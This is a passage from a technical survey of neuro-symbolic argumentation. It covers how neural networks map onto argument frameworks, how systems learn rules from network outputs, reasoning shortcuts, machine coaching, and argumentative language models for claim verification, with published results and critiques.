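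In the translation, each argument gets an input unit, a hidden unit and an output unit, connected by positive weights so that the argument supports itself. For every attack, a negative weight connects the attacker's hidden unit to the target's output unit. The choice of weights determines which attacks succeed. In one example, the positive weights are 5, an attack with a weight below −12.2 succeeds, and one with a weight above −1.4 fails unless other attacks add to it.

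Three of the arguments form a chain. "Hal compensates Carla" attacks "it is wrong to infringe property rights", which attacks "Hal was justified". Suppose both attacks succeed and all three arguments start out active. On the first pass, the network switches off both attacked arguments. The outputs then become the new inputs. On the second pass, the property argument is no longer active, so "Hal was justified" comes back on. A third pass changes nothing, and the arguments still active are the ones in Dung's grounded set.

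With all six arguments in the example, Hal is justified whether life or property ranks higher. The argument that Hal compensates Carla also stands if property ranks higher, but not if life does. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that a network of this kind exists for every framework they consider.

People can understand this network because they wrote the arguments before anyone built the units. Training can make the units match those arguments less closely. In another example, four arguments attack one another in a way that makes the network cycle forever. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained it on one example in which arguments A and C should both prevail, and it then settled on accepting both, even though A attacks C. Training had weakened the attack from −4.0 to −3.2 and strengthened C's own weight from 4.0 to 4.8, so the attack no longer succeeded, although the labels had not changed.

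Adding weights can also create unintended effects. *A neural cognitive model of argumentation with application to legal inference* (d'Avila Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb, 2013) describes an argument with a weight of 3 that two attackers with weights of −2 can defeat only together. When a designer wants arguments to attack jointly, the model gives them a shared hidden unit that becomes active only if all of them are active.

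### Reading a neural network as arguments

Potyka shows that an ordinary feed-forward network with logistic units already has the form of an argumentation framework with base scores.

| In the network | In the framework |
|---|---|
| Unit | Argument |
| Positive weight | Support |
| Negative weight | Attack |
| Bias, a constant added to the unit's weighted sum | Base score |
| Activation | Strength |

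The strength s(a) of an argument a with base score b(a) comes from the strengths of the arguments c that attack or support it:

s(a) = φ( ln[b(a) / (1 − b(a))] + Σ w(c, a) × s(c) ), where φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w(c, a) is the weight of the connection from c to a, and φ is the logistic function. The logarithm converts the base score into a bias. A base score of 0.5 gives a bias of ln 1 = 0.

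If the supporters in the penguin example each have a weight of 1 and the attacker has a weight of −1, the sum is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7 and the claim's strength is φ(0.7), or about 0.668. This is just above two thirds, so the network's rule accepts a claim that DF-QuAD leaves uncertain. For the employment claim, the rule gives 0.35. Alfano and colleagues report 0.62 and use it as evidence that formulas can give opposite results, but 0.62 does not follow from their equation.

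This reading applies to any logistic unit. In Potyka's terms, the unit in the first section, with incoming weights of 1.5 and −2, is an argument with a base score of 0.5, one supporter, one attacker and a final strength of 0.72. Giordano (2021) reaches a similar correspondence through a logic of weighted if-then statements in *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back*.

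Potyka checks the network's rule against 14 properties that researchers want from a gradual semantics and finds that it satisfies nearly all of them. It falls short only when a base score is exactly 0 or 1, because attacks and supports can't change such a score. The rule also does better than some formulas designed for argumentation.

With weights, the supporter's strength can express how likely it is that the bird walks like a penguin, and the weight can express how much that matters. A single base score mixes the two. Training might also teach the network to discount repeated evidence. If the walk and the waddle always appear together, giving each a weight of 0.5 produces the same total effect as one argument with a weight of 1. But if only one appears in a new photograph, it has half the effect it should.

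Cycles are harder to handle because the strengths depend on one another, so the program has to update them repeatedly. With DF-QuAD, two arguments that start at 1 and attack each other keep alternating between 0 and 1 together. Potyka proves that strengths always settle under the network's rule if the largest weight multiplied by the largest number of incoming connections is less than 4. When repeated updates don't settle, changing the strengths continuously instead of in jumps often helps. In the DF-QuAD example, both strengths then settle at 0.5.

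### Why the units are still not reasons

Potyka's correspondence is a mathematical fact about how the numbers combine, and it does not identify the claim any hidden unit represents. The zoologist who could not dispute an activation of 0.72 still cannot dispute it when it is called "an argument with a strength of 0.72". In the insulin example the statements came first, but in a trained image classifier people usually name only the inputs and outputs, leaving the hidden units without statements.

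As Potyka acknowledges, networks also remain hard to understand when read as arguments, because they are so large and dense. For example, two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each have a million attacks and supports between them.

The arguments may also depend on arbitrary details of the network. An engineer could replace one hidden unit with two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, without changing the network's outputs. The framework would then have two arguments instead of one. If these arguments were the network's reasons, the network would have gained a reason without behaving any differently.

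A person cannot always judge the arguments one at a time, even in a small framework with clear labels. Naudot and colleagues give an example in which removing either of two arguments alone strengthens a claim, but removing both weakens it. This is a problem for any explanation that lists how much each argument contributed, including those that researchers extract from trained networks.

Potyka sees more promise in starting with a small framework that people can read. A framework without cycles is also a sparse neural network, so the usual training methods can adjust its base scores and weights while the arguments keep the names people gave them.

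## Can the neural modules and the argument layer learn from each other?

Training can adjust the base scores and weights of existing arguments, but often nobody has written the arguments yet, or the network cannot yet recognise the concepts they use. In their 2023 roadmap, Proietti and Toni distinguish three settings according to which part the designer starts with.

| The designer starts with | The system learns | What passes between the parts |
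|---|---|---|
| A trained network | The arguments | Facts, from the network to the argument layer only |
| The arguments | The network | Concepts that would explain the right answer |
| Neither | Both | Errors in the answer, traced back through the arguments to the network |

Proietti and Toni considered the third setting the hardest, and in 2023 they knew of no argumentation system that worked that way.

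### Learning arguments from a network's output

ABA Learning is a method for learning assumption-based argumentation from examples. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2026), in *ABA Learning with Applications to Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate it with three simple pictures. Pictures 1 and 2 belong to a class and picture 3 does not. Picture 1 has a red triangle above a green circle, and picture 3 has one red triangle above another. The program learns in four steps:

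1. It memorises that picture 1 belongs to the class.
2. It replaces the picture's name with facts about the picture, which gives the rule that any picture with a red triangle in the top left belongs. This correctly covers picture 2 but wrongly covers picture 3.
3. It adds an assumption to the rule, namely that nothing makes the triangle an exception.
4. It memorises the upper triangle in picture 3 as an exception, then generalises again: a red triangle above another red triangle is an exception.

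The result has the same form as the rules about Tweety, with an exception that attacks the general rule's assumption.

Jacob, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning*, built a system in which a network first turns an image into numerical features. A method called *slot attention* then divides these among a fixed number of slots, for example ten for a picture with up to nine objects and a background. The slots start with random values and compete for parts of the image over several rounds, until each one ideally holds a single object. Small networks predict the shape, colour, size and position of the object in each slot. The program keeps the most likely value for each property and records it as a fact, such as "object 3 is blue".

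To classify a new image, the program adds the image's facts to the learned rules and computes the stable sets. It assigns the image to a class only if every stable set supports that conclusion, so it gives the same answer when the stable sets disagree as when none of them supports the class.

The two parts learn from different information. The network trains on images in which someone has labelled every object's properties. Only the rule learner uses the classes, and it never uses the images.

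Jacob and colleagues first tested the system on SHAPES, a set of simple drawings, with six classes they had defined by rules. The network trained on 12,000 images, while the rule learner used only ten positive and ten negative examples per class. Accuracy was between 96% and 99% for four classes. It was lower for the two that depend on how objects are arranged, at 86% for a red triangle to the left of a green circle and 75% for a red circle above a blue square.

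The second test, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes of computer-generated 3D scenes. The system was 69% accurate, compared with 65% for an ordinary image classifier and 85% for the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner. The Concept Learner also uses slot attention but makes the final classification with another network. Jacob and colleagues suggest this difference may explain its higher accuracy.

Some of the learned rules were only roughly right. For images with a blue square, the system learned to look for a square that was neither red nor green. This works if the only colours are red, green and blue, but the rule would also match a yellow square. For scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, the system learned to look for a cube that was not small, which also matched many scenes from another class. More examples might have corrected such rules, but the learner's running time grew significantly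 as Jacob and colleagues added them, and longer runs tended to produce complicated rules that fitted the examples too closely.

*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues) describes a similar system that starts from written legal cases. Its neural networks learned to find ten yes-or-no facts in a case description, such as whether someone suffered damage and whether another person's act caused it. ABA Learning then used 1,000 cases to learn when the other person has a duty to pay. A language model wrote the descriptions from lists of facts, so they were not real court documents.

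The results depended heavily on the quality of the extracted facts. With a legal language model whose weights stayed fixed, the F1 score was 0.66 for the facts and 0.59 for the verdicts. Retraining the language model raised these scores to about 0.81 and 0.78, and using a separate model for each fact raised them to about 0.83 and 0.81. The complete system did better than classifiers built on language models with fixed weights, but worse than models retrained to predict the verdict directly. On a second set of cases, about welfare benefits, it came within 5% of the retrained model.

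Nothing passes back from the rules to the network, so training treats all ten facts as equally important, even if one determines many verdicts and another is not used by any rule.

The rules were also less readable than the method is supposed to make them. One exception has eight conditions, and its label shows that the program had introduced at least 29 assumptions. Readable rules can be wrong, too. In one short example, the learned rules require someone to pay for damage *unless* their act caused it. This fits the two cases shown but reverses a basic principle of liability. A lawyer who read the rules would probably notice the error, but it would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

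### Training a network through known rules

Sometimes people know the rules but have no labels for the concepts, so the training data give only the final answer for each input. Tsamoura and Michael train the network by abduction. The program works back from the right answer to every combination of concepts that would produce it, and training makes those combinations more likely.

Suppose the input is two images of handwritten digits, each known to be 1, 2 or 3, and the label is their sum, 3. The network returns these probabilities:

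| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The likeliest reading is 1 and 1, which gives the wrong sum. Abduction finds two readings that give the right one:

- 1 and 2, with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- 2 and 1, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The network therefore gives the right answer a total probability of 0.38. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. The first reading accounts for 0.28/0.38, or about 74%, of the total, so the target for the second image is 74% for "2" and 26% for "1". The network had given "1" the higher probability, and training now moves it towards "2", although nobody labelled that image.

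The rules can take almost any form, because training uses only the list of readings they allow. With an argument layer, the list would contain the combinations of concepts that make the right answer acceptable.

In 2020, Tsamoura and Michael compared their program, NeuroLog, with three others on puzzles made from images of digits, symbols and road signs. (The version published in 2021 has a third author, Timothy Hospedales.) Each program trained on 3,000 examples and ran ten times. The table shows average accuracy on some of the puzzles.

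| Puzzle | NeuroLog | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in a 2 × 2 grid | 91.7% | 88.4% | 89.5% | 75.5% |
| Arithmetic with three images | 95.0% | 93.4% | 27.5% | 69.7% |
| Arithmetic with five images | 92.2% | timed out | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Small chess boards | 94.1% | not tested | timed out | 0.3% |

ABL also uses abduction, but it keeps only one reading for each example. If that reading is wrong, ABL trains the network on a mistake. Longer puzzles have more wrong readings to choose from. NeurASP's accuracy on arithmetic with three images ranged from 15% to 94%, depending on its random starting weights.

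Tsamoura and Michael also tried keeping only the readings closest to the network's guess. On the chess boards, this cut training time from 3,576 to 2,189 seconds, and the network's final accuracy was 92.7%. But after 1,000 training steps the network was only 51% accurate, compared with 74% when the program kept every reading, because an untrained network's guesses are unreliable.

These experiments are several years old and used very small puzzles. They show that final answers can be enough to train a network, and that keeping every possible explanation of an answer helps. But the percentages measure final answers, so they do not show whether the network learned the right concepts.

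### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when a system gives accurate answers that follow its rules, but its network has learned the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the car stop every time. More data of the same kind does not help, even if every label and rule is correct, because this network gives the same answers as one that has learned the right concepts.

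The mistake matters when someone uses the concepts for anything else. If a passenger asks why the car stopped, the system reports a red light that isn't there. If an engineer adds a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights, an ambulance with this network may fail to stop for a pedestrian.

Whether a shortcut exists depends on both the rules and the examples. Suppose every pair of digits in the training data sums to 4. A network that swaps 1 and 3 but reads other digits correctly gets every answer right, because 3 and 1 have the same sum as 1 and 3. A single pair of 1 and 2, labelled 3, would expose the swap, because the network would read it as 3 and 2, which sum to 5. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a network reads every pair that sums to 10 as 8 and 2. Ordinary training cannot correct a shortcut like this, because the loss is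 already as low as it can go.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for shortcuts in advance by searching for other ways to assign meanings to the concepts while still satisfying the same constraints. Passing a test that swaps concepts two at a time does not rule out every shortcut, because a different assignment may change three or more concepts at once.

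One alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that there are none is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. When Takemura and colleagues' program finds shortcuts, it adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. For the car, a rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently would work if the training data include cases where the difference affects the answer.

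Labelling a few concepts directly also helps. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* proposes labelling one image of each digit so that training can distinguish the right assignment from the others. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a related remedy based on prototypes, or typical examples. Labelling ten digits takes almost no effort, but labelling a concept such as "small hippocampus" requires a specialist, and one scan may not show how much the concept varies between patients. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling every property of every object, which takes far more work.

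### Learning both parts together

Thoma and colleagues' program, described earlier, learned a network and a list of rules together, but it started with eight concepts that people had chosen. Gradual AA-CBR, the system Gould and Toni (2025) present in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, works without a list of intermediate concepts. Each training example is an argument for its label. Examples with the same label can support one another, and examples with different labels can attack one another.

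Suppose the training data contain a sparrow, which flies, and a penguin, which does not. The penguin is more exceptional, so it attacks the sparrow. If the new case is a robin, the program treats the penguin as irrelevant and weakens it, then predicts "flies". If the new case is another penguin, the stored penguin keeps its strength and the program predicts "does not fly".

The system learns what counts as exceptional. It gives each case x a score h(x), a weighted sum of the case's features. The degree to which case a is more exceptional than case b is

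φ( T × (h(a) − h(b)) )

where φ is the logistic function and T is a constant that the designer chooses. If T is 2, h(a) is 1.5 and h(b) is 0.5, the result is φ(2), or about 0.88. In the other direction it is 0.12. The program turns these numbers into attacks and supports, and keeps only the stronger of the two directions so that the cases do not attack each other. It also weakens an attack if a similar case with the attacker's label lies between attacker and target.

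Each class has a *target argument*, which starts at the same strength as the others. The program computes every argument's final strength with a version of the network rule that Potyka studied, and picks the class whose target argument is strongest. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can use an error in the answer to adjust the feature weights, which changes both how strong each case is and which cases it attacks.

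The table shows the best accuracy that Gould and Toni observed for each system. The network had no hidden layers. The older system, AA-CBR, uses cases as arguments but does not learn weights.

| Dataset | Gradual AA-CBR | Network | AA-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Glioma, low or high grade | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Breast tumours, benign or malignant | 0.95 | 0.98 | not applicable |
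| Iris species | 0.97 | 0.97 | not applicable |

The iris test had only 30 flowers, so 0.97 means 29 right answers. The larger problem is that training is unreliable, because the system usually starts out putting every case in the same class and often keeps doing so. On the iris data, training worked from 79% of the starting weights that Gould and Toni tried, but the figure was only 16% on breast tumours and 11% on glioma.

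*Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) describes a later version that replaces the weighted sum with deep networks, which can process images. The new system also keeps only five representative cases per class instead of all the training data. The older system needs a table with an entry for every pair of cases, so 30,000 cases would need 900 million entries. In the new tests, it ran out of memory on five of the six non-image datasets. On the sixth, glioma, its average F1 score over five runs was 0.34, while Deep Arguing scored 0.82. The gap between that 0.34 and the 0.86 in the table shows how much the earlier result depended on choosing the best run.

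Deep Arguing's F1 score was higher than a comparable network's on four of nine datasets and at most 1.3 percentage points lower on another four. On the ninth, which involves predicting the outcome of a chess endgame, it scored 76% and the network 82%. Its lead on images is weak evidence because the networks it beat were not strong. The comparison network averaged 94% on handwritten digits, where good networks exceed 99%.

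In one of Gould and Toni's examples, the system classifies a photograph as a ship. Its diagram shows that it treated nearly all the stored truck images, but only one of the stored ship images, as irrelevant to the photograph. A person can therefore see which images determined the answer, but not why a particular truck is irrelevant, because that depends on unnamed features. The design has no named concepts between the image and the answer, so it avoids the problem of wrongly learned concepts but also gives people fewer statements to dispute. Gould and Toni add that the system cannot use background knowledge. In February 2026, De Angelis and colleagues still listed end-to-end learning, in which the network and the rules are trained together, as an open question for their own method.

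### Coaching with counterarguments

In all these systems, the only thing a person contributes during learning is labels. Machine coaching, which Michael developed for the two-part model described earlier, lets a person correct the reasons themselves. A round of coaching works like this:

1. The system makes a decision.
2. The coach asks for the reason, whether or not the decision is right.
3. The system gives the argument behind it. The coach can ask for the reasons behind each part of that argument too.
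4. If an argument is missing or unacceptable, the coach offers a counterargument.
5. The system adds the counterargument and gives it priority over every existing argument that conflicts with it.

For example, the system might conclude that an ostrich flies because it is a bird. The coach replies that birds over a metre tall do not fly. Later, the system concludes that a crane does not fly because it is over a metre tall, and the coach replies that tall birds with long, thin bills do fly. The newer argument takes priority for cranes, while the earlier one still applies to ostriches. The coach did not have to think of cranes in the first round, because a counterargument only has to work for the case at hand.

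Under the priority rule, the coach doesn't have to rank arguments, but a mistaken new argument overrides earlier ones. If a tired coach says that birds near water do not fly, that argument overrides the one about cranes. Two coaches who disagree could also keep overruling each other.

Michael reports a formal guarantee that coaching converges efficiently, so that with high probability the system will give reasons that agree with the coach's in a large fraction of future situations. Random checks of the system's reasons can support a claim like this, as they could for a controller's confident answers. If 5% of the reasons were bad, 59 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reason. The checks have to start again whenever the system changes.

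Guarantees of this kind, which computer scientists call "probably approximately correct", depend on several assumptions. Future situations must come from the same source as those used for coaching, so a system coached on British birds has no guarantee in Australia. The coach must notice bad reasons and object to them consistently, and the available concepts and rules must be able to express what the coach wants. The guarantee covers only agreement with the coach, who may be mistaken. If the coach believes that all tall birds are flightless, a successfully coached system can still be wrong about cranes.

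Checking reasons takes time, so Michael suggests alternating between periods of use and periods of coaching. Where people can tell objectively whether a decision was right, coaching could resume after a certain number of wrong decisions and examine only those. This saves effort but misses right decisions made for bad reasons, including reasoning shortcuts. Also checking a random sample of right decisions would catch some of these.

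An objection can also become a training example. When a user of ARES, a perfume recommender that De Angelis and colleagues describe, objects to amber, the program generates a fictional perfume that contains amber, labels it as disliked, and uses ABA Learning to revise its rules. The user doesn't have to state a rule, but the program may generalise wrongly from the example. With coaching, the person controls how general the correction is.

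Neither method repairs the network by itself. If a car reports a red light where the coach can see a pedestrian, adding arguments about red lights will not teach the network to recognise pedestrians. Michael proposes following each round of coaching with a round of neural training that uses the corrected arguments to supervise the network, as in Tsamoura and Michael's method. This works only if the arguments lead to different decisions for a red light and a pedestrian. Otherwise, the network also needs a label for what is in the image, which a coach who is already checking the reasons could easily supply.

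Michael cites evidence from psychology that people find it easy to offer counterarguments, but this does not show that their counterarguments would teach a system well over hundreds of rounds. Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, surveyed attempts to combine the two fields and called the lack of user studies a crucial gap.

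## Does it work when a language model supplies the arguments?

In machine coaching, a person has to think of every counterargument, but a language model can write them instead. Given the conclusion that an ostrich flies because it is a bird, the model could generate the counterargument that ostriches are flightless, even if nobody had put ostriches on a list of concepts. The fixed vocabulary that limits Michael's design is then unnecessary, because any sentence the model can write can serve as an argument.

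A language model writes its arguments as free text, and any of them may be false, irrelevant, or a rewording of another. In the bird example, the program could tell from the form of the rules which arguments conflicted. A program can't do that with free text, so it relies on a score for how good each argument is, and that score usually comes from a language model too.

### Argumentative LLMs

The best-known method of this kind comes from Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. An argumentative LLM (large language model) decides whether a claim is true in four steps:

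1. The program asks the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it has no convincing argument to offer.
2. For each argument, the model gives its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. This becomes the base score.
3. The DF-QuAD formula computes the claim's strength.
4. If the strength is above 0.5, the program labels the claim true. Otherwise it labels it false.

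A larger version also asks for a supporter and an attacker of each argument, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

For example, the Mixtral model answered "false" to the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, both directly and after writing out its reasoning. When it instead generated arguments for and against the claim, it scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking argument at 0.70. If the claim starts from a neutral base score of 0.5, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the program labels it true. The published strength is 0.75, which fits a version in which the model also sets the claim's base score, here at about 0.71.

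That choice of starting point matters a lot. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, the claim is judged true exactly when the supporter scores higher than the attacker. If the model has already scored the claim at 0.8, that score strongly influences the verdict, because the attacker has to beat the supporter by at least 0.375 to change it.

Freedman and colleagues tested both versions on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared the method with asking the model directly, asking it only for a confidence, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows accuracy for some of the models, with one argument on each side.

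| Model and claims | Direct | Chain of thought | Confidence only | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, claim scored too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
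| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

In the full results, the best argumentative version beat all three alternatives in six of the 22 combinations of model and set of claims. Most of the differences are small, and with 500 claims, an accuracy of 0.80 is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. Freedman and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method performs comparably with chain-of-thought prompting. They say its main advantage is that it gives an explicit set of reasons a person can contest.

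However, the arguments added little accuracy. Averaged over the 22 combinations, starting from the model's own score for the claim instead of a neutral score raised accuracy by almost six points. Compared with using the model's score alone, adding one argument on each side raised accuracy by only about a third of a point. A second layer of arguments did not consistently help either.

### Scoring arguments against each other

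The problem may be the scores. A model that rates each argument separately might give 0.8 to both a strong argument and a weak but fluent one. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead has a judge model compare every supporter with every attacker. It uses the wins and losses to estimate a strength θ for each argument, where argument a beats argument b with probability θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b). It then averages each argument's strength with its original score and combines these averages much as DF-QuAD does.

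ART usually beat argumentative LLMs and, according to its abstract, outperforms strong baselines. But with the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the simpler methods were more accurate on all three sets of claims. On claims from StrategyQA, for example, direct prompting was 81.0% accurate and chain-of-thought prompting 82.4%, compared with 75.8% for ART and 68.4% for an argumentative LLM.

ART did better with smaller models, beating both simple methods in 7 of 12 combinations, but the 70B model was the judge in those tests. On the StrategyQA claims, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 58.2% with direct prompting to 71.4% with ART, but reached only 59.2% when it judged its own arguments. Most of the improvement therefore came from the larger model, which was 81.0% accurate on the same claims with direct prompting.

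Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, extract arguments from existing debates and score them using the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its output, which may differ from the argument's quality. Asking the model directly for a score has held up fairly well against more complex methods.

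### Training a model to argue

Argumentative LLMs use language models without further training. In *inference-time argumentation*, Freedman and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to write arguments and another to score them. The system can also answer "uncertain", which counts as a valid verdict when the evidence on a claim conflicts.

The generator writes as many supporting and attacking arguments as it considers correct. All of them bear directly on the claim, so there is only one layer. The claim always starts at 0.5, which means that the model's first opinion can't decide the verdict on its own. With this start, DF-QuAD reduces to

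strength = 0.5 + (S − A) / 2

where S and A are again the combined support and attack. Under the cut-offs of one third and two thirds, the claim is true if S exceeds A by at least 1/3, false if A exceeds S by at least 1/3, and uncertain otherwise.

The score model reads the claim, one argument, and whether that argument supports or attacks the claim. A language model turns this text into a list of numbers, and a small network turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. In the first of two training phases, only the small network learns. It imitates the scores that the language model gives when asked before this training, which provides a sensible starting point.

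The second phase uses only the correct verdict for each claim, with true counted as 1, uncertain as 0.5 and false as 0. The program computes the claim's strength and squares the difference between that strength and the verdict's value. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, training can pass this error back through it to every score, and from there into the score model.

The penguin claim from earlier had supporters of 0.8 and 0.5, an attacker of 0.6 and a strength of 0.65. If the claim is true, the loss is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. Slightly raising the 0.8 supporter increases the strength by 0.25 times that amount, compared with 0.10 times for the 0.5 supporter. Lowering the attacker increases the strength by 0.5 times the reduction. Training therefore adjusts the attacker most, because the two supporters already overlap.

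Nobody has to label individual arguments, which saves work, but without those labels training can't distinguish a good argument for a true claim from a bad one, so it raises the scores of both. The score model also reads the claim, so it could learn to judge the claim directly and then give high scores to whichever side agrees with that judgement. This would be a kind of reasoning shortcut, because the verdicts would be right but the scores would not measure the quality of the arguments.

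One of Freedman and colleagues' tests suggests that this is a real risk. GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and the team measured how well each score model reproduced that order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The untrained model scored 0.878, while the trained model with the most accurate verdicts on their main test scored 0.709. GPT-5's rankings may be imperfect, however.

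Two optional additions to the loss address this. One penalises the score model when it gives different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. The other penalises it unless each argument scores at least 0.1 higher than any weaker one in its set. With both, agreement with the rankings rose to 0.921, but accuracy on the main test fell from 0.677 to 0.584. Retraining the same version with the quadratic energy formula raised accuracy to 0.680, so it may be possible to improve agreement with the rankings without losing accuracy.

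### Rewarding the generator

The generator learns by reinforcement learning. For each training claim, it writes two sets of arguments. The score model, now fixed, scores them, and the formula computes the claim's strength. The generator earns 100 points if the verdict is right. Otherwise the reward falls steadily as the strength moves away from the nearest cut-off. For a true claim with strength v below two thirds, it is

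200 × v / (2/3) − 100

A strength of 0.5 scores 50 points and a strength of 0 scores −100. Output that the program can't split into supporting and attacking arguments scores −1,000. For each claim, training then makes the higher-scoring set of arguments more likely relative to the other set.

This reward, too, depends only on the verdict. A generator that wrote three good arguments for a true claim and left out a serious objection could earn the full 100 points. A reader who wants both sides might have found that objection more useful than any of the three arguments.

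### How well the trained system did

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and 1,000 training claims. The first test set, TFU, has 750 claims, split almost equally among true, false and uncertain. The second has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, and 1,190 of them are false. A system that always answered "false" would be right on 68% of the AVeriTeC claims, so the table gives *balanced accuracy* for that set, which averages the accuracy on the three kinds of claim. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on either test.

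| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled claims | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments, every score 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments, trained generator only | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Arguments, score model trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.677 | 0.460 |
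| Arguments, score model trained on Qwen's arguments, with both additions | 0.590 | 0.471 |
| Trained generator with the GPT-5 score model | 0.668 | 0.458 |

The score model trained on GPT-5's arguments beat untrained argumentation by about nine points on TFU and five on AVeriTeC. It also did best on separate validation claims, so the team did not single it out because of its test results. The same model scored only 0.588 on TFU after the first phase, so most of its gain there came from passing the error back through the formula.

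The best argumentative version's lead over the best direct predictor, 0.677 against 0.659, is much less certain. The difference is about 14 claims out of 750, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.643 to 0.712 and 0.624 to 0.692) overlap heavily. On AVeriTeC, the best direct predictor was ahead, at 0.485 against 0.471, again with overlapping intervals. A different argumentative version did best on each test.

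The comparison on TFU is also somewhat uneven. The best score model trained on arguments from GPT-5, a much stronger model, while the direct predictors trained only on claims and labels. When the score model trained on Qwen's own arguments without the two additions, it reached only 0.588.

The TFU claims may also allow a shortcut. True and false claims come from StrategyClaim, while uncertain ones come from a collection of debate topics, such as whether robots in manufacturing lead to better products. The training claims have a similar split. A system could learn to recognise the style of a debate topic and answer "uncertain" without weighing arguments. This could help direct predictors too, but it makes TFU a weaker test of whether a system can recognise conflicting evidence. The AVeriTeC claims all come from one source, and no argumentative version performed best on them.

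Training the generator brought only small gains, of less than one point on TFU and two on AVeriTeC. It took 11 to 19 hours on three graphics processors, while the second phase of training the score model took 10 to 20 minutes. The two trained parts together did slightly worse than the best score models with the original arguments. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the score model may not suit the trained generator's arguments because it was trained on different ones. They propose training the two together or in turns.

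When the score-model experiments were repeated with Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, trained argumentation again beat untrained argumentation, by 2.5 points on TFU and 3.7 on AVeriTeC. But direct prediction still scored higher than trained argumentation, at 0.524 against 0.517 on TFU and 0.444 against 0.404 on AVeriTeC.

Because the system has only a single layer of arguments, no argument can attack a supporting argument that depends on a factual mistake, so only the score model can detect the mistake. No argument can defend another either, so the system lacks much of what Dung's theory was designed to handle, and its formula just compares two totals. The system also retrieves no evidence, so it judges claims such as "As of August 22, 2020, all government schools in India are being privatised" using only what an 8-billion-parameter model retained from training.

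### What about stronger models?

Published tests of the whole method appear to have used only models well behind today's frontier. Freedman and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only on MedClaim. GPT-5 generated training arguments for the later system but was not itself tested.

Newer models are good at some of the skills involved. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified arguments from three debate websites with 86% to 96% accuracy. This suggests that a frontier model would make fewer mistakes about which side an argument supports. The result doesn't show that a verdict computed from the model's arguments would be more accurate than the model's direct answer, because a stronger model also gives better direct answers.

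Direct prompting beat the argumentative methods with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which is discouraging. One plausible reason is that a model that can already answer correctly must still write the best case it can for the wrong side, and a strong case for that side makes the score model's task harder. A test on a frontier model would need to use the same model for every role and give both methods the same amount of computation.

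### Arguing over retrieved documents

A language model can also take its arguments from documents. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats each passage as an argument with a base score of 0.5. The model labels whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and the program discards the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other, and the program computes the strengths with the quadratic energy formula.

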